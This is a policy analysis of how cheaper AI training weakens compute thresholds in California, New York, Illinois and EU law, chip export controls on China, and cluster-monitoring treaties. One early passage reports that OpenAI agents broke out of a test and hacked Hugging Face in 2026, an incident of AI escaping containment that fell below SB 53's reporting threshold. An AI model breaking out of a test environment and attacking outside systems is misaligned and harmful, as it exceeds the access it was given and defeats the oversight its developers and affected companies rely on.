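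The revenue test, which narrows the law, was proposed by a California State Assembly committee to avoid overburdening smaller startups. The committee set it at $100 million, and legislators later raised it to $500 million. According to a later Assembly analysis, they also removed a power that would have let the Attorney General adjust the law's scope. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

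A company above both of SB 53's thresholds can still have nothing to report, because the law defines a critical incident mainly by the harm it causes. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials concluded that the event did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

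New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its compute threshold is 10^26, the same as California's, according to 机器之心. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports a revenue threshold of $500 million, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that developers have 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also places duties on "large frontier developers". *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

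No federal law sets a compute threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and allowed the Commerce Department to revise that number, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. Congress has passed none of them, so it has not settled which models a federal law would cover.

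### Three years of cheaper training

Suppose a model with some dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train today, exactly the US threshold. The table shows how many operations the same capability would take in later years if training efficiency improves at the yearly rates researchers have estimated. The costs assume the rental prices at which a GPT-4-sized run costs $100 million, and ignore any fall in chip prices.

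| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations after one year | Operations after three years | Cost after three years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $19 million | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $2.3 million | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 | $120,000 | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | $2,300 | 7 months |

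The American threshold misses the capability as soon as methods improve at all. Europe's lower number adds between seven months and two years.

The 60-fold row is hard to believe over three years, because it implies that a developer could train the model with less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. A narrow skill might be trainable with that little compute, but probably not a wide range of abilities, judging by the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. Even the slowest rate would make a fixed threshold ineffective, since the compute needed for the capability falls below both thresholds in just over two years.

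A threshold that misses old capabilities could still catch new ones if they first appear in the largest training runs, as Pilz and colleagues expected. Two recent cases weaken that assumption.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the stronger GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Earlier numbered versions of GPT had each used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before.

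This happened because OpenAI changed how it trained the model after pretraining. Until late 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that this let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. For example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and time, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding.

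A tenfold cut in training compute can change a model's legal status. A model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations meets both California's and Europe's definitions, but one trained with 3 × 10^25 meets only Europe's. If the smaller run produces the better model, California's definition covers only the weaker one.

OpenAI's total use of compute probably rose at the same time. Its estimated spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Legal thresholds exclude the compute used for experiments, so a company can use more compute to develop a model while reporting less.

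Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. Expanding post-training had taken little compute because it started from a small base, but by one estimate it was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate it would soon make up a large part of the total, and the next big model would need more compute than GPT-4.5. However, the same analysis, published three days before California enacted SB 53, also found that most leading models since GPT-4 had used less than about three times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4 used an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, so most of these models used less than about 6 × 10^25, which is below the law's threshold.

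### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026 a frontier developer reported much the same about its own models. Kaplan and his colleague Sam McCandlish said that most of that year's Claude releases, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used far fewer. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer that put no limit on the pace of its own research could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations. It would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

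Several details affect what the disclosure means for the law:

- The figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that McCandlish clarified this on Twitter. California counts both, so Anthropic did not get below the line by leaving out a stage that the law includes.
- The disclosure covers most of the released models, which implies that some took more. In a reply to backslashN, the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov says the wording is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceeding 10^26 operations, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26, and that methods found since would cut this to about 10^26.
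- Anthropic's unreleased models, which are stronger, are outside the claim.
- The clarification that backslashN relays says nothing about synthetic data, the text that a model generates for training another. Europe's count includes it, according to the preamble to the AI Act. California counts the original run and whatever the developer later does to the same model. A figure that is right for California could therefore be too low for Europe.

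If Anthropic has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations, it remains a frontier developer under California's SB 53 and has to keep its published framework, but that framework covers only its frontier models. When it releases a Claude model trained with fewer operations, SB 53 does not require a transparency report, and the law encourages but does not require Anthropic to report a critical incident involving that model. A rival that reached the same capability without ever training a model above that threshold would have no duties under SB 53.

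Anthropic has an interest in this debate because it has asked since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, and the disclosure supports that request. But the disclosure would be awkward for a company to invent, since it draws attention to models that escape regulation, and Epoch AI's earlier estimates of the leading models point in the same direction.

### Does compute still work as a first filter?

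Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that compute, though not a precise measure of danger, tracks capability well enough to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and that this closer look, such as testing the model, should determine what the developer has to do. Compute is also more practical than benchmark scores or numbers of users, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can check it against the chips and time that a run takes. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to weigh similar qualities when it reviews the definitions: whether a company can tell in advance if the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

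Sara Hooker, then the head of a research group at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work. She wrote that smaller models were overtaking larger ones, that techniques applied after training could add a lot of capability for little compute, and that nobody had shown that risk changes at 10^25 or 10^26 operations in particular. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a related objection that year when he vetoed SB 1047, a California bill, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

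Evidence since 2024 supports Hooker's view that compute predicts capability only loosely. In Mertens and colleagues' data, a company's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times more efficiently than its models at the 10th. The European and American thresholds differ by only a factor of ten, so the choice between them matters less than how efficiently a developer trains its models.

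Heim and Koessler's argument still holds, because a filter can work even when compute is only loosely related to risk, if the threshold is low enough. A threshold of 10^25 operations would miss fewer dangerous models but cover more harmless ones. The burden of covering a harmless model is small if the threshold triggers a notification and a set of tests, but much greater if it triggers a ban or a licence. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the state laws on similar grounds, arguing that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

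Their argument fails if leading developers can train the most capable models below the threshold. Anthropic's disclosure indicates that this has happened with the 10^26 threshold. It is less clear whether it has happened with the 10^25 threshold, because Anthropic has not published figures for individual models.

Britain avoids the problem by having no threshold. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers. Ansari observes that such a system cannot go out of date in the same way but depends on companies continuing to take part.

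### Lowering the number

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold as methods improve. Anthropic's proposal would lower the American threshold to Europe's level of 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that this would impose costs on smaller developers and favour better-funded ones. He put the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed cutoff, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His figure may be right for some companies, but it does not fit most of the Claude models released this year.

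A run of 10^25 operations costs about $50 million at the prices used above, so the smaller developers are still wealthy companies. A revenue test like California's would also exempt many of them from the heavier duties, and Anthropic's proposal concerns large developers. Sacks's objection gets stronger each time the threshold falls. To keep pace with a capability that needs one-sixth as much compute each year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 5 × 10^23 after three years. A run of that size would then cost a couple of million dollars, which university groups and ordinary software companies could afford.

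Changing the number is also slow, at least in California. The California Department of Technology stopped taking public comments on the definitions on 1 June 2026 (*Transparency in Frontier AI Act*), six months before Anthropic published its figures. If the department recommends a new number by 1 January 2027 and the legislature adopts it that year, the change would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. By then, the compute needed to reach the capability the department had in mind will have fallen by a further factor of 3 to 60.

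SB 1047 would have avoided some of this delay by giving a state agency the power to set compute thresholds by regulation from 2027 (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). The European Commission has a comparable power, but it faces pressure to raise its threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically, because the compute used for leading models had been doubling about every six months.

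### Indexing the threshold to the frontier

A legislature could define the threshold relative to the largest current training runs, for example as a tenth of the biggest known run or the top few per cent of each year's models. Hooker favoured a moving threshold of this kind over a fixed one. SB 53 takes a somewhat similar approach. The Department of Technology's task is to keep the definition applying to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which could mean raising the threshold as well as lowering it.

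An indexed threshold suits a law that is mainly about new and unknown capabilities, because it always covers the largest runs and never spreads to small companies. It works badly for known dangers. Suppose the biggest run today takes 10^27 operations and the threshold is set at a tenth of that, 10^26. If the biggest runs grow fourfold a year, the threshold rises to 6.4 × 10^27 in three years. By then, at the slowest rate in the table, a capability that once needed 10^26 operations needs only 3.7 × 10^24, so the threshold is more than 1,700 times too high to cover it.

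The index also depends on knowing how much compute the largest runs used, and regulators rely on the companies for that information. One wasteful run would raise the threshold for everyone. Epoch AI notes that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more compute than most leading models without clearly outperforming them. If the most efficient developer is also the most capable, a threshold tied to the largest runs could miss the company that is most important to regulate.

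Regulators could instead index the threshold to effective compute, lowering it each year in line with measured efficiency gains. They would have to choose a rate, and published estimates of the annual gain range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. The gains are also hard to measure because companies keep the most important ones secret.

### Triggering duties by company

Lawmakers can regulate the developer instead of the training run. Revenue, spending and staff numbers do not fall when a company finds a better training method, and accountants already check most of these figures. Anthropic spends billions of dollars on compute every quarter, so a rule based on research spending would cover the company whether training its models took 10^25 operations or 10^27.

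The revenue tests in California and New York apply on top of the compute test, so they can only exempt companies from the laws' heavier duties. A company trigger solves the problem of cheaper training only if it can cover a company whose models fall below the compute threshold.

One proposed ballot measure comes closer. The California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* lists six measures of a developer's size:

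- a valuation above $10 billion, where AI makes up a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI
- training that uses more than 10^26 operations, or another number that a commission sets
- more than 500 employees working on AI.

Counting capital and research spending matters because some well-funded companies sell nothing. A developer that keeps its strongest system for its own research could have little revenue and so fall outside SB 53's heavier duties. The measure also has a separate test for frontier capability, so size alone would not be enough to meet it.

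In December 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and state senator Josh Becker went further with a bill to limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI companies can devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own stronger successors. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter. The companies would file monthly safety reports, with independent verification. The caps would apply to research compute, which the training thresholds don't cover. They would not apply to a sixth company that moved up quickly, at least until the state revised the list.

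### Small groups and copiers

Company triggers work well for regulating frontier developers, which are few, rich and easy to find. They fail against a small group that trains a strong model cheaply. The startup Magic's largest run on its current recipe took about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below every threshold in force and would still be below the American one if it were lowered to 10^25. An indexed threshold would move further above it each year. In SB 53's findings, legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may come to pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that this may need further legislation.

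Companies that build on another developer's model are even harder to cover. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. A company that downloads an open-weight model and adapts it with a little extra training appears to fall outside that definition, however much compute the original developer used. So does a company that trains a separate model on a stronger model's answers, because the law does not count the compute used to train the stronger model. Epoch AI asks whether a smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger model that wrote its synthetic training data.

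Legislators have tried to regulate copies. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models produced by distilling a frontier model, if the compute cost more than $5 million. SB 1047 covered some fine-tuned models, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. These minimums are meant to exempt ordinary users of AI, but they also exempt most copiers. Distilling R1 into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model would take about 8 × 10^20 operations and cost about $4,000 at the prices above, less than a thousandth of New York's minimum.

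Europe's fallback handles this problem better than any change to the threshold's value would. The Commission can designate a small company's model based on its test results, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. But the Commission has to know that the model exists, which is likely if the model is on sale in Europe and unlikely if a group keeps it to itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that informed SB 53, similarly advised lawmakers to allow for replacing the metric as well as updating its value.

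A state can also remove the threshold for some duties. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California in November 2026, sets out recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. These standards would reach a company like Magic, but they would also cover many companies whose models pose no serious danger, so the standards for those companies would have to be light or the tests cheap. A group that trains in secret would ignore the standards, and the state would have to find the group's chips before it could enforce them.

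## Do chip export controls still work against a developer that trains efficiently?

Export controls limit which chips a developer can buy, so unlike legal thresholds, they do not rely on developers to count their own operations. Their effect still depends on training efficiency, because a developer that needs fewer operations also needs fewer chips. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, which it had trained with about a tenth of the chip-hours that Meta used for a model of similar quality. Critics of the American controls on China took V3 as evidence that efficient training had defeated the controls.

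### The controls in force in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, first restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022. That rule, BIS (2022), also covered computers containing such chips and some chipmaking equipment. BIS has changed the controls repeatedly since.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls, on chips that were both fast and well connected to other chips |
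| October 2023 | End of the connection test; new test of performance density; licences for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips |
| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that supply a lot of compute to Chinese companies; licences for five more countries; formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule |

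BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100, working on 16-bit numbers, has a TPP of about 15,800. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, which announced the 2023 changes, explains that the performance density test is meant to prevent workarounds, such as combining many small chips that each fall below the TPP limit.

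BIS normally refuses these licences. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made an exception for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, including the H200. The exporter must certify that shipments to China will not delay American customers' orders or exceed half of the product's shipments to those customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

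The Chinese government now restricts the supply of American chips as well. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology, did not allow large-scale imports. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

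Chinese companies can also use chips abroad. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it operates, a requirement since November 2023. Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad until 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Recommender systems for commercial uses such as online shopping and social media are exempt. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips, though most American-owned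 customers there need only report.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit for significant compute at a combined TPP of 12 million, whether in one data centre or across several linked ones. That is about 760 H100s. Data centres that already supplied more than this have 90 days to obtain a licence. A separate rule, which would extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, remains on hold until 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

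### Four methods behind DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with the 2022 US export rule. The H800 did arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. The US extended its controls to the H800 in 2023. V3 is therefore at least as much evidence of a weakness in the first rule as it is evidence that efficiency can replace chips.

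Mixture of experts saves operations. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and one more that every token uses. A router scores the 256 experts for each token and picks the best eight, so only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters work on any one token. If every parameter had worked on every token, pretraining would have taken 6 × 10^25 operations, 18 times the actual 3.3 × 10^24. The real gain is less than 18-fold, because a model that used all its parameters would also have learned more from the same text.

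The experts are on different chips, so the chips must exchange data at every such layer. This made the H800's slow links a serious handicap. DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic.

Low-precision training saves chip-hours without reducing the number of operations. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of V3's matrix multiplications. An H800 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, twice its 16-bit speed. Shorter numbers cause larger rounding errors, which DeepSeek limited by dividing each matrix into blocks with separate scales, so that one unusually large number distorts only its own block. It also added up partial results in 32-bit numbers and kept a precise copy of the parameters for the updates. TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so the chip's rating is the same at 8 bits as at 16, but the developer gets up to twice as many operations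 a second from it at 8 bits.

Multi-head latent attention mainly saves memory when the model runs. While a transformer writes, it stores a key and a value for every earlier token in every layer, so that it need not recalculate them. Attention has many "heads", each with its own keys and values. In a network of V3's dimensions, standard attention would store 128 heads × 128 numbers × 2, or 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 does the following instead:

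1. It multiplies the token's internal representation by a matrix that compresses it to 512 numbers.
2. It stores those 512 numbers, and 64 more that carry the token's position.
3. When the heads need their keys and values, it rebuilds them from the 512 numbers with other matrices.

Storing 576 numbers per token in each layer, instead of 32,768, reduces memory use 57-fold. For a text of 100,000 tokens, V3's 61 layers need about 7 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, compared with 400. Other developers had already reduced this memory use in a different way. Llama 3.1-405B lets groups of heads share keys and values and stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, 3.6 times as many as V3. V3's method does little for pretraining. It helps with serving customers and with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at each problem, and it reduces the need for the high-bandwidth memory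 that BIS restricted in December 2024.

Multi-token prediction gets more learning from each token. An ordinary model learns at each position only from its prediction of the next token. V3 has a small extra module that also predicts the token after that, and the training procedure minimises

loss = L₁ + λ × L₂

where L₁ is the ordinary loss, L₂ is the extra module's loss and λ is its weight, 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 afterwards. In DeepSeek's tests on smaller models, this raised most benchmark scores, but the company did not convert the improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. The module also speeds up writing. It guesses a token ahead, the main model checks the guess, and 85 to 90 per cent of the guesses are right, so V3 produces text about 1.8 times as fast.

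### What the 2.788 million chip-hours leave out

The final training run of V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours, or 57 days on 2,048 chips. Pretraining accounted for 2.664 million hours, training on longer texts for 119,000 and post-training for 5,000. DeepSeek priced each hour at $2, which gives the widely quoted figure of $5.6 million.

The figure is credible for what it covers, because performing 3.3 × 10^24 operations in 2.664 million chip-hours requires each chip to run at about 35 per cent of its 16-bit speed, which is normal for large runs. Llama 3.1-405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 11.5 times as many as V3, and 11 times as many chip-hours. Almost the whole difference in chip-hours comes from the number of operations. Meta's model is not a mixture of experts, so every parameter works on every token. Comparing V3 with it makes DeepSeek look more exceptional than a comparison with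 a leading mixture-of-experts model would.

DeepSeek's report says the cost excludes earlier research and experiments on the design, methods and data. The figure also excludes salaries, the purchase of the chips and the reinforcement learning that later turned V3 into R1. As a rough guide to the compute used in experiments, the large runs Magic has listed since late 2024 took about five times as many operations in total as its biggest run on the current recipe. If the ratio at DeepSeek was similar, the compute behind V3 cost closer to $30 million.

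A developer needs enough chips for its experiments as well as for the final training run, so a government that based its export limits on the size of DeepSeek's final run would underestimate how many chips such a company needs.

### From V3 to V4

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are used for each token. According to the figure Magic used in its comparison, training it took 9.67 × 10^24 operations, about three times as many as V3. DeepSeek's training compute therefore grew roughly 2.2-fold a year over the 16 months between the two models, while the compute for notable models had been growing about fourfold a year. Export controls are one possible reason for the slower growth, though DeepSeek may also have preferred a cheaper model.

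V4's efficiency gains are largest at inference. Nvidia reports that V4's new form of attention needs 73 per cent fewer operations per token than V3.2's and 90 per cent less memory for stored keys and values. If arithmetic is the bottleneck, the same chips can serve almost four times as many tokens, which frees some of the chips for research.

DeepSeek acknowledges in its technical report that V4 "falls marginally short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and Tom's Hardware puts the difference at three to six months of development. V4 is ahead on some narrower tasks. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro won 350 of 527 comparisons with Gemini 3.1 Pro on reports written in Chinese.

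Reports disagree about which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Tom's Hardware reported that it used Huawei's Ascend chips, which would mean the training did not depend on Nvidia, but other reports doubted this. Huawei confirmed that V4 runs on Ascend hardware, and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training the V4 models on a Huawei cluster, but neither establishes which chips were used for pretraining. Investigators have also looked into whether DeepSeek obtained restricted Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore. If it did, its results partly reflect poor enforcement, which is a different problem from efficient training.

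### What happens to a tenfold gap when methods improve

The argument that efficiency defeats the controls is that a developer with a tenth of the chips can make up for the shortage with a method that needs a tenth of the operations. The shortage also gives it a strong reason to look for such a method. As methods improve, the chips that China already has can train a better model each year.

The reply is that the developer with more chips can use the same method. Amodei, in an essay that Josephson cites, writes that frontier companies regularly find efficiency gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. He says companies respond by spending more on training, because a more capable model is worth so much. So the leader doesn't stop at the follower's level when training becomes more efficient. According to Epoch AI, efficiency closes the gap only if it helps developers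 with little compute much more than it helps their rivals.

Suppose the leader trains with 10^26 operations and the follower with 10^25, and a new method cuts the operations needed to a sixth. The table shows their effective compute, measured against the old method, in several hypothetical cases. The last column converts the gap into time, assuming as before that the leader's effective compute grows 24-fold a year.

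| Case | Leader | Follower | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the old method | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10-fold | 9 months |
| Both adopt the new method | 6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 10-fold | 9 months |
| The gain is half as large at the follower's scale | 6 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 20-fold | 11 months |
| The follower is four months behind on methods | 6 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 18-fold | 11 months |
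| Both adopt it, and the follower gains a further fourfold from distillation | 6 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 2.5-fold | 3.5 months |
| Only the follower has the new method | 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.7-fold | 2 months |

Only the last two rows support the claim that efficiency defeats the controls. The advantage in the last row is unlikely to persist, particularly for a company such as DeepSeek that publishes its methods and model weights. Distillation gives a more durable advantage, because the leader has little to learn from a weaker model's outputs. But it works only while the leader sells access to a strong model, which chip controls don't directly affect.

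The cases can also occur together. Suppose the gain is half as large at the follower's scale, the follower is four months late, and distillation provides a factor of four. The gap is then about ninefold, almost its original size. Nobody has measured these factors well enough to say which combination describes Chinese developers today.

The access effect operates even when the gap stays tenfold. A capability that took 5 × 10^25 operations with the old method was beyond the follower's reach and is now within it. The controls can therefore keep the follower behind without stopping it from reaching any particular capability.

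### Can Chinese developers close the gap?

In April 2026 Epoch AI concluded that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot fully make up for the shortfall, though it said that the evidence was limited and that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models might change this. Its main example of the gap compares Anthropic's spending with that of MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two of the smaller Chinese developers. ByteDance and Alibaba have large internet businesses and can afford many more chips, so the gap between the leading American and Chinese companies is probably narrower.

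Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap between the United States and China has not changed much, and that this explains why the capability gap has not changed much either. The gap in training compute has grown, though not dramatically. Epoch AI thinks the overall gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, but is much less certain about the longer term. American companies are building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars and hold millions of chips, while Chinese companies face export controls and a domestic chip industry that is still behind. Smuggling, renting compute and faster domestic production could offset some of China's disadvantage.

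Tang Jie, whom Epoch AI describes as Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". He knows firsthand the constraints on a Chinese developer, and a company that sells AI gains little by saying it is falling behind. But Chinese developers also want more chips and more state support, and a warning like this helps them ask for both.

Statistical evidence also led Mertens and colleagues to conclude that a company or country is unlikely to keep a lead at the frontier without better access to compute than its rivals. DeepSeek has a modest efficiency advantage in their data, which makes it look less unusual than its reputation suggests.

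Measured lags are the best evidence that the controls have not caused the widening that Tang describes. On general benchmarks, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are three to four months behind, compared with the nine months that a tenfold gap in effective compute would produce. But distillation and tuning to benchmarks can make a follower look closer than it is, and tests that developers train for less often, such as the joint British and American test of Kimi K3's cyberattack skills, show larger differences.

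Two disclosures from late 2026 also suggest that a compute gap matters less than Epoch AI assumed in April. Most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. V4-Pro's run was therefore within about a factor of ten of them, and Anthropic got part of its lead from better methods. Magic matched V4-Pro's pretraining loss with a fiftieth of the operations, and a Chinese developer with a few thousand chips could in principle do the same. Neither case shows how a developer with a tenth as many chips could overtake an equally efficient leader.

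### What the controls can still achieve

People who support the controls want different things from them, and efficiency affects each one differently.

The controls are best suited to keeping China's strongest models behind America's. For this purpose, only the ratio of the two countries' effective compute matters, and methods that both use leave it unchanged. Selling chips to China can change the ratio much more than a typical efficiency gain. At 30 per cent of their top speed, 10,000 H200s perform about 2.3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, more than twice V4-Pro's training run. The 600,000 in Hong Kong could perform about 1.4 × 10^27, more than 140 times that run. If Beijing released them and developers could use them together, the gap in compute would shrink considerably without any new method. The controls have probably helped to preserve an American lead, but that lead amounts to months,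 and distillation offsets part of the controls' effect.

Delaying a fixed capability, such as the ability to write working exploits, is harder. Suppose the first model with the capability takes ten times more compute than Chinese developers can use. If their compute grows 2.2-fold a year, as DeepSeek's did between V3 and V4, and the operations needed fall by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, they reach the capability in about six to fifteen months. That delay is useful if defenders spend it on work such as fixing the software that the new exploits would attack. Narrow skills may arrive sooner. Mertens and colleagues found that on difficult mathematics problems, the most efficient tenth of models used compute at least 186 times more efficiently than the least efficient tenth, compared with 41 times on the broader test.

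Like a legal threshold, the new limit on renting becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. A Chinese company can still rent just under 760 H100s from one foreign data centre without triggering the licence requirement. A training run like V3's would take about five months on that many chips, and Magic's run that matched V4-Pro's pretraining loss would take about eight days. If methods improve sixfold a year, BIS would have to lower the limit to about 126 chips after one year and 21 after two to keep the same capabilities out of reach, and by then it would cover clusters that ordinary businesses rent.

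The controls slow the discovery of better methods less than they slow training. Most of the methods in Barnett's catalogue needed far less compute than Chinese developers have, and DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in 2024, after BIS had tightened the controls. Josephson expects the controls to hinder methods that researchers can find and confirm only in large runs, while improvements that work at any scale keep accumulating. Chinese developers also learn from published American research, so a delay in their own discoveries delays the methods they use by less.

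Chip export controls may slow a developer's research more as AI systems take over more of the work. In Greenblatt's formula, a developer with the same labour as its rival but a tenth of the research compute improves its methods about a third as fast. That holds while people supply the labour, but AI labour runs on chips, so a developer that relies on it and has a tenth of the chips has roughly a tenth of both inputs. By the same formula, its research would run at a tenth of its rival's speed.

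## How long can governments rely on monitoring large clusters?

Export controls determine who can buy advanced chips, while cluster monitoring covers chips that somebody already owns. Monitoring can prevent the training of dangerous models only if training one takes a large cluster, governments can find every cluster of that size, and any model that a developer can train on a smaller cluster is safe. Better training methods make all three conditions harder to meet, because they shrink the clusters that governments have to find.

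### An agreement to limit training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that relies on this kind of monitoring. All four authors, including Barnett, work at MIRI. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to do it safely. The United States and China would lead the treaty's coalition, and each would have a veto.

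| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Report in advance, approval by inspectors, approved methods only |
| More than 10^24 operations | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical technology |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

Governments would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on one job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would come near the limit.

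Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and sensors for power, heat and network traffic would monitor the declared facilities. Operators would declare their workloads, and inspectors could rerun some of them to check whether the results matched. A training run in the middle range would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

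Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips as the limit partly because of training time. At half their top speed for 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s need a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A hidden cluster just under the limit could therefore reach the monitored range, but would take impractically long to reach the banned one.

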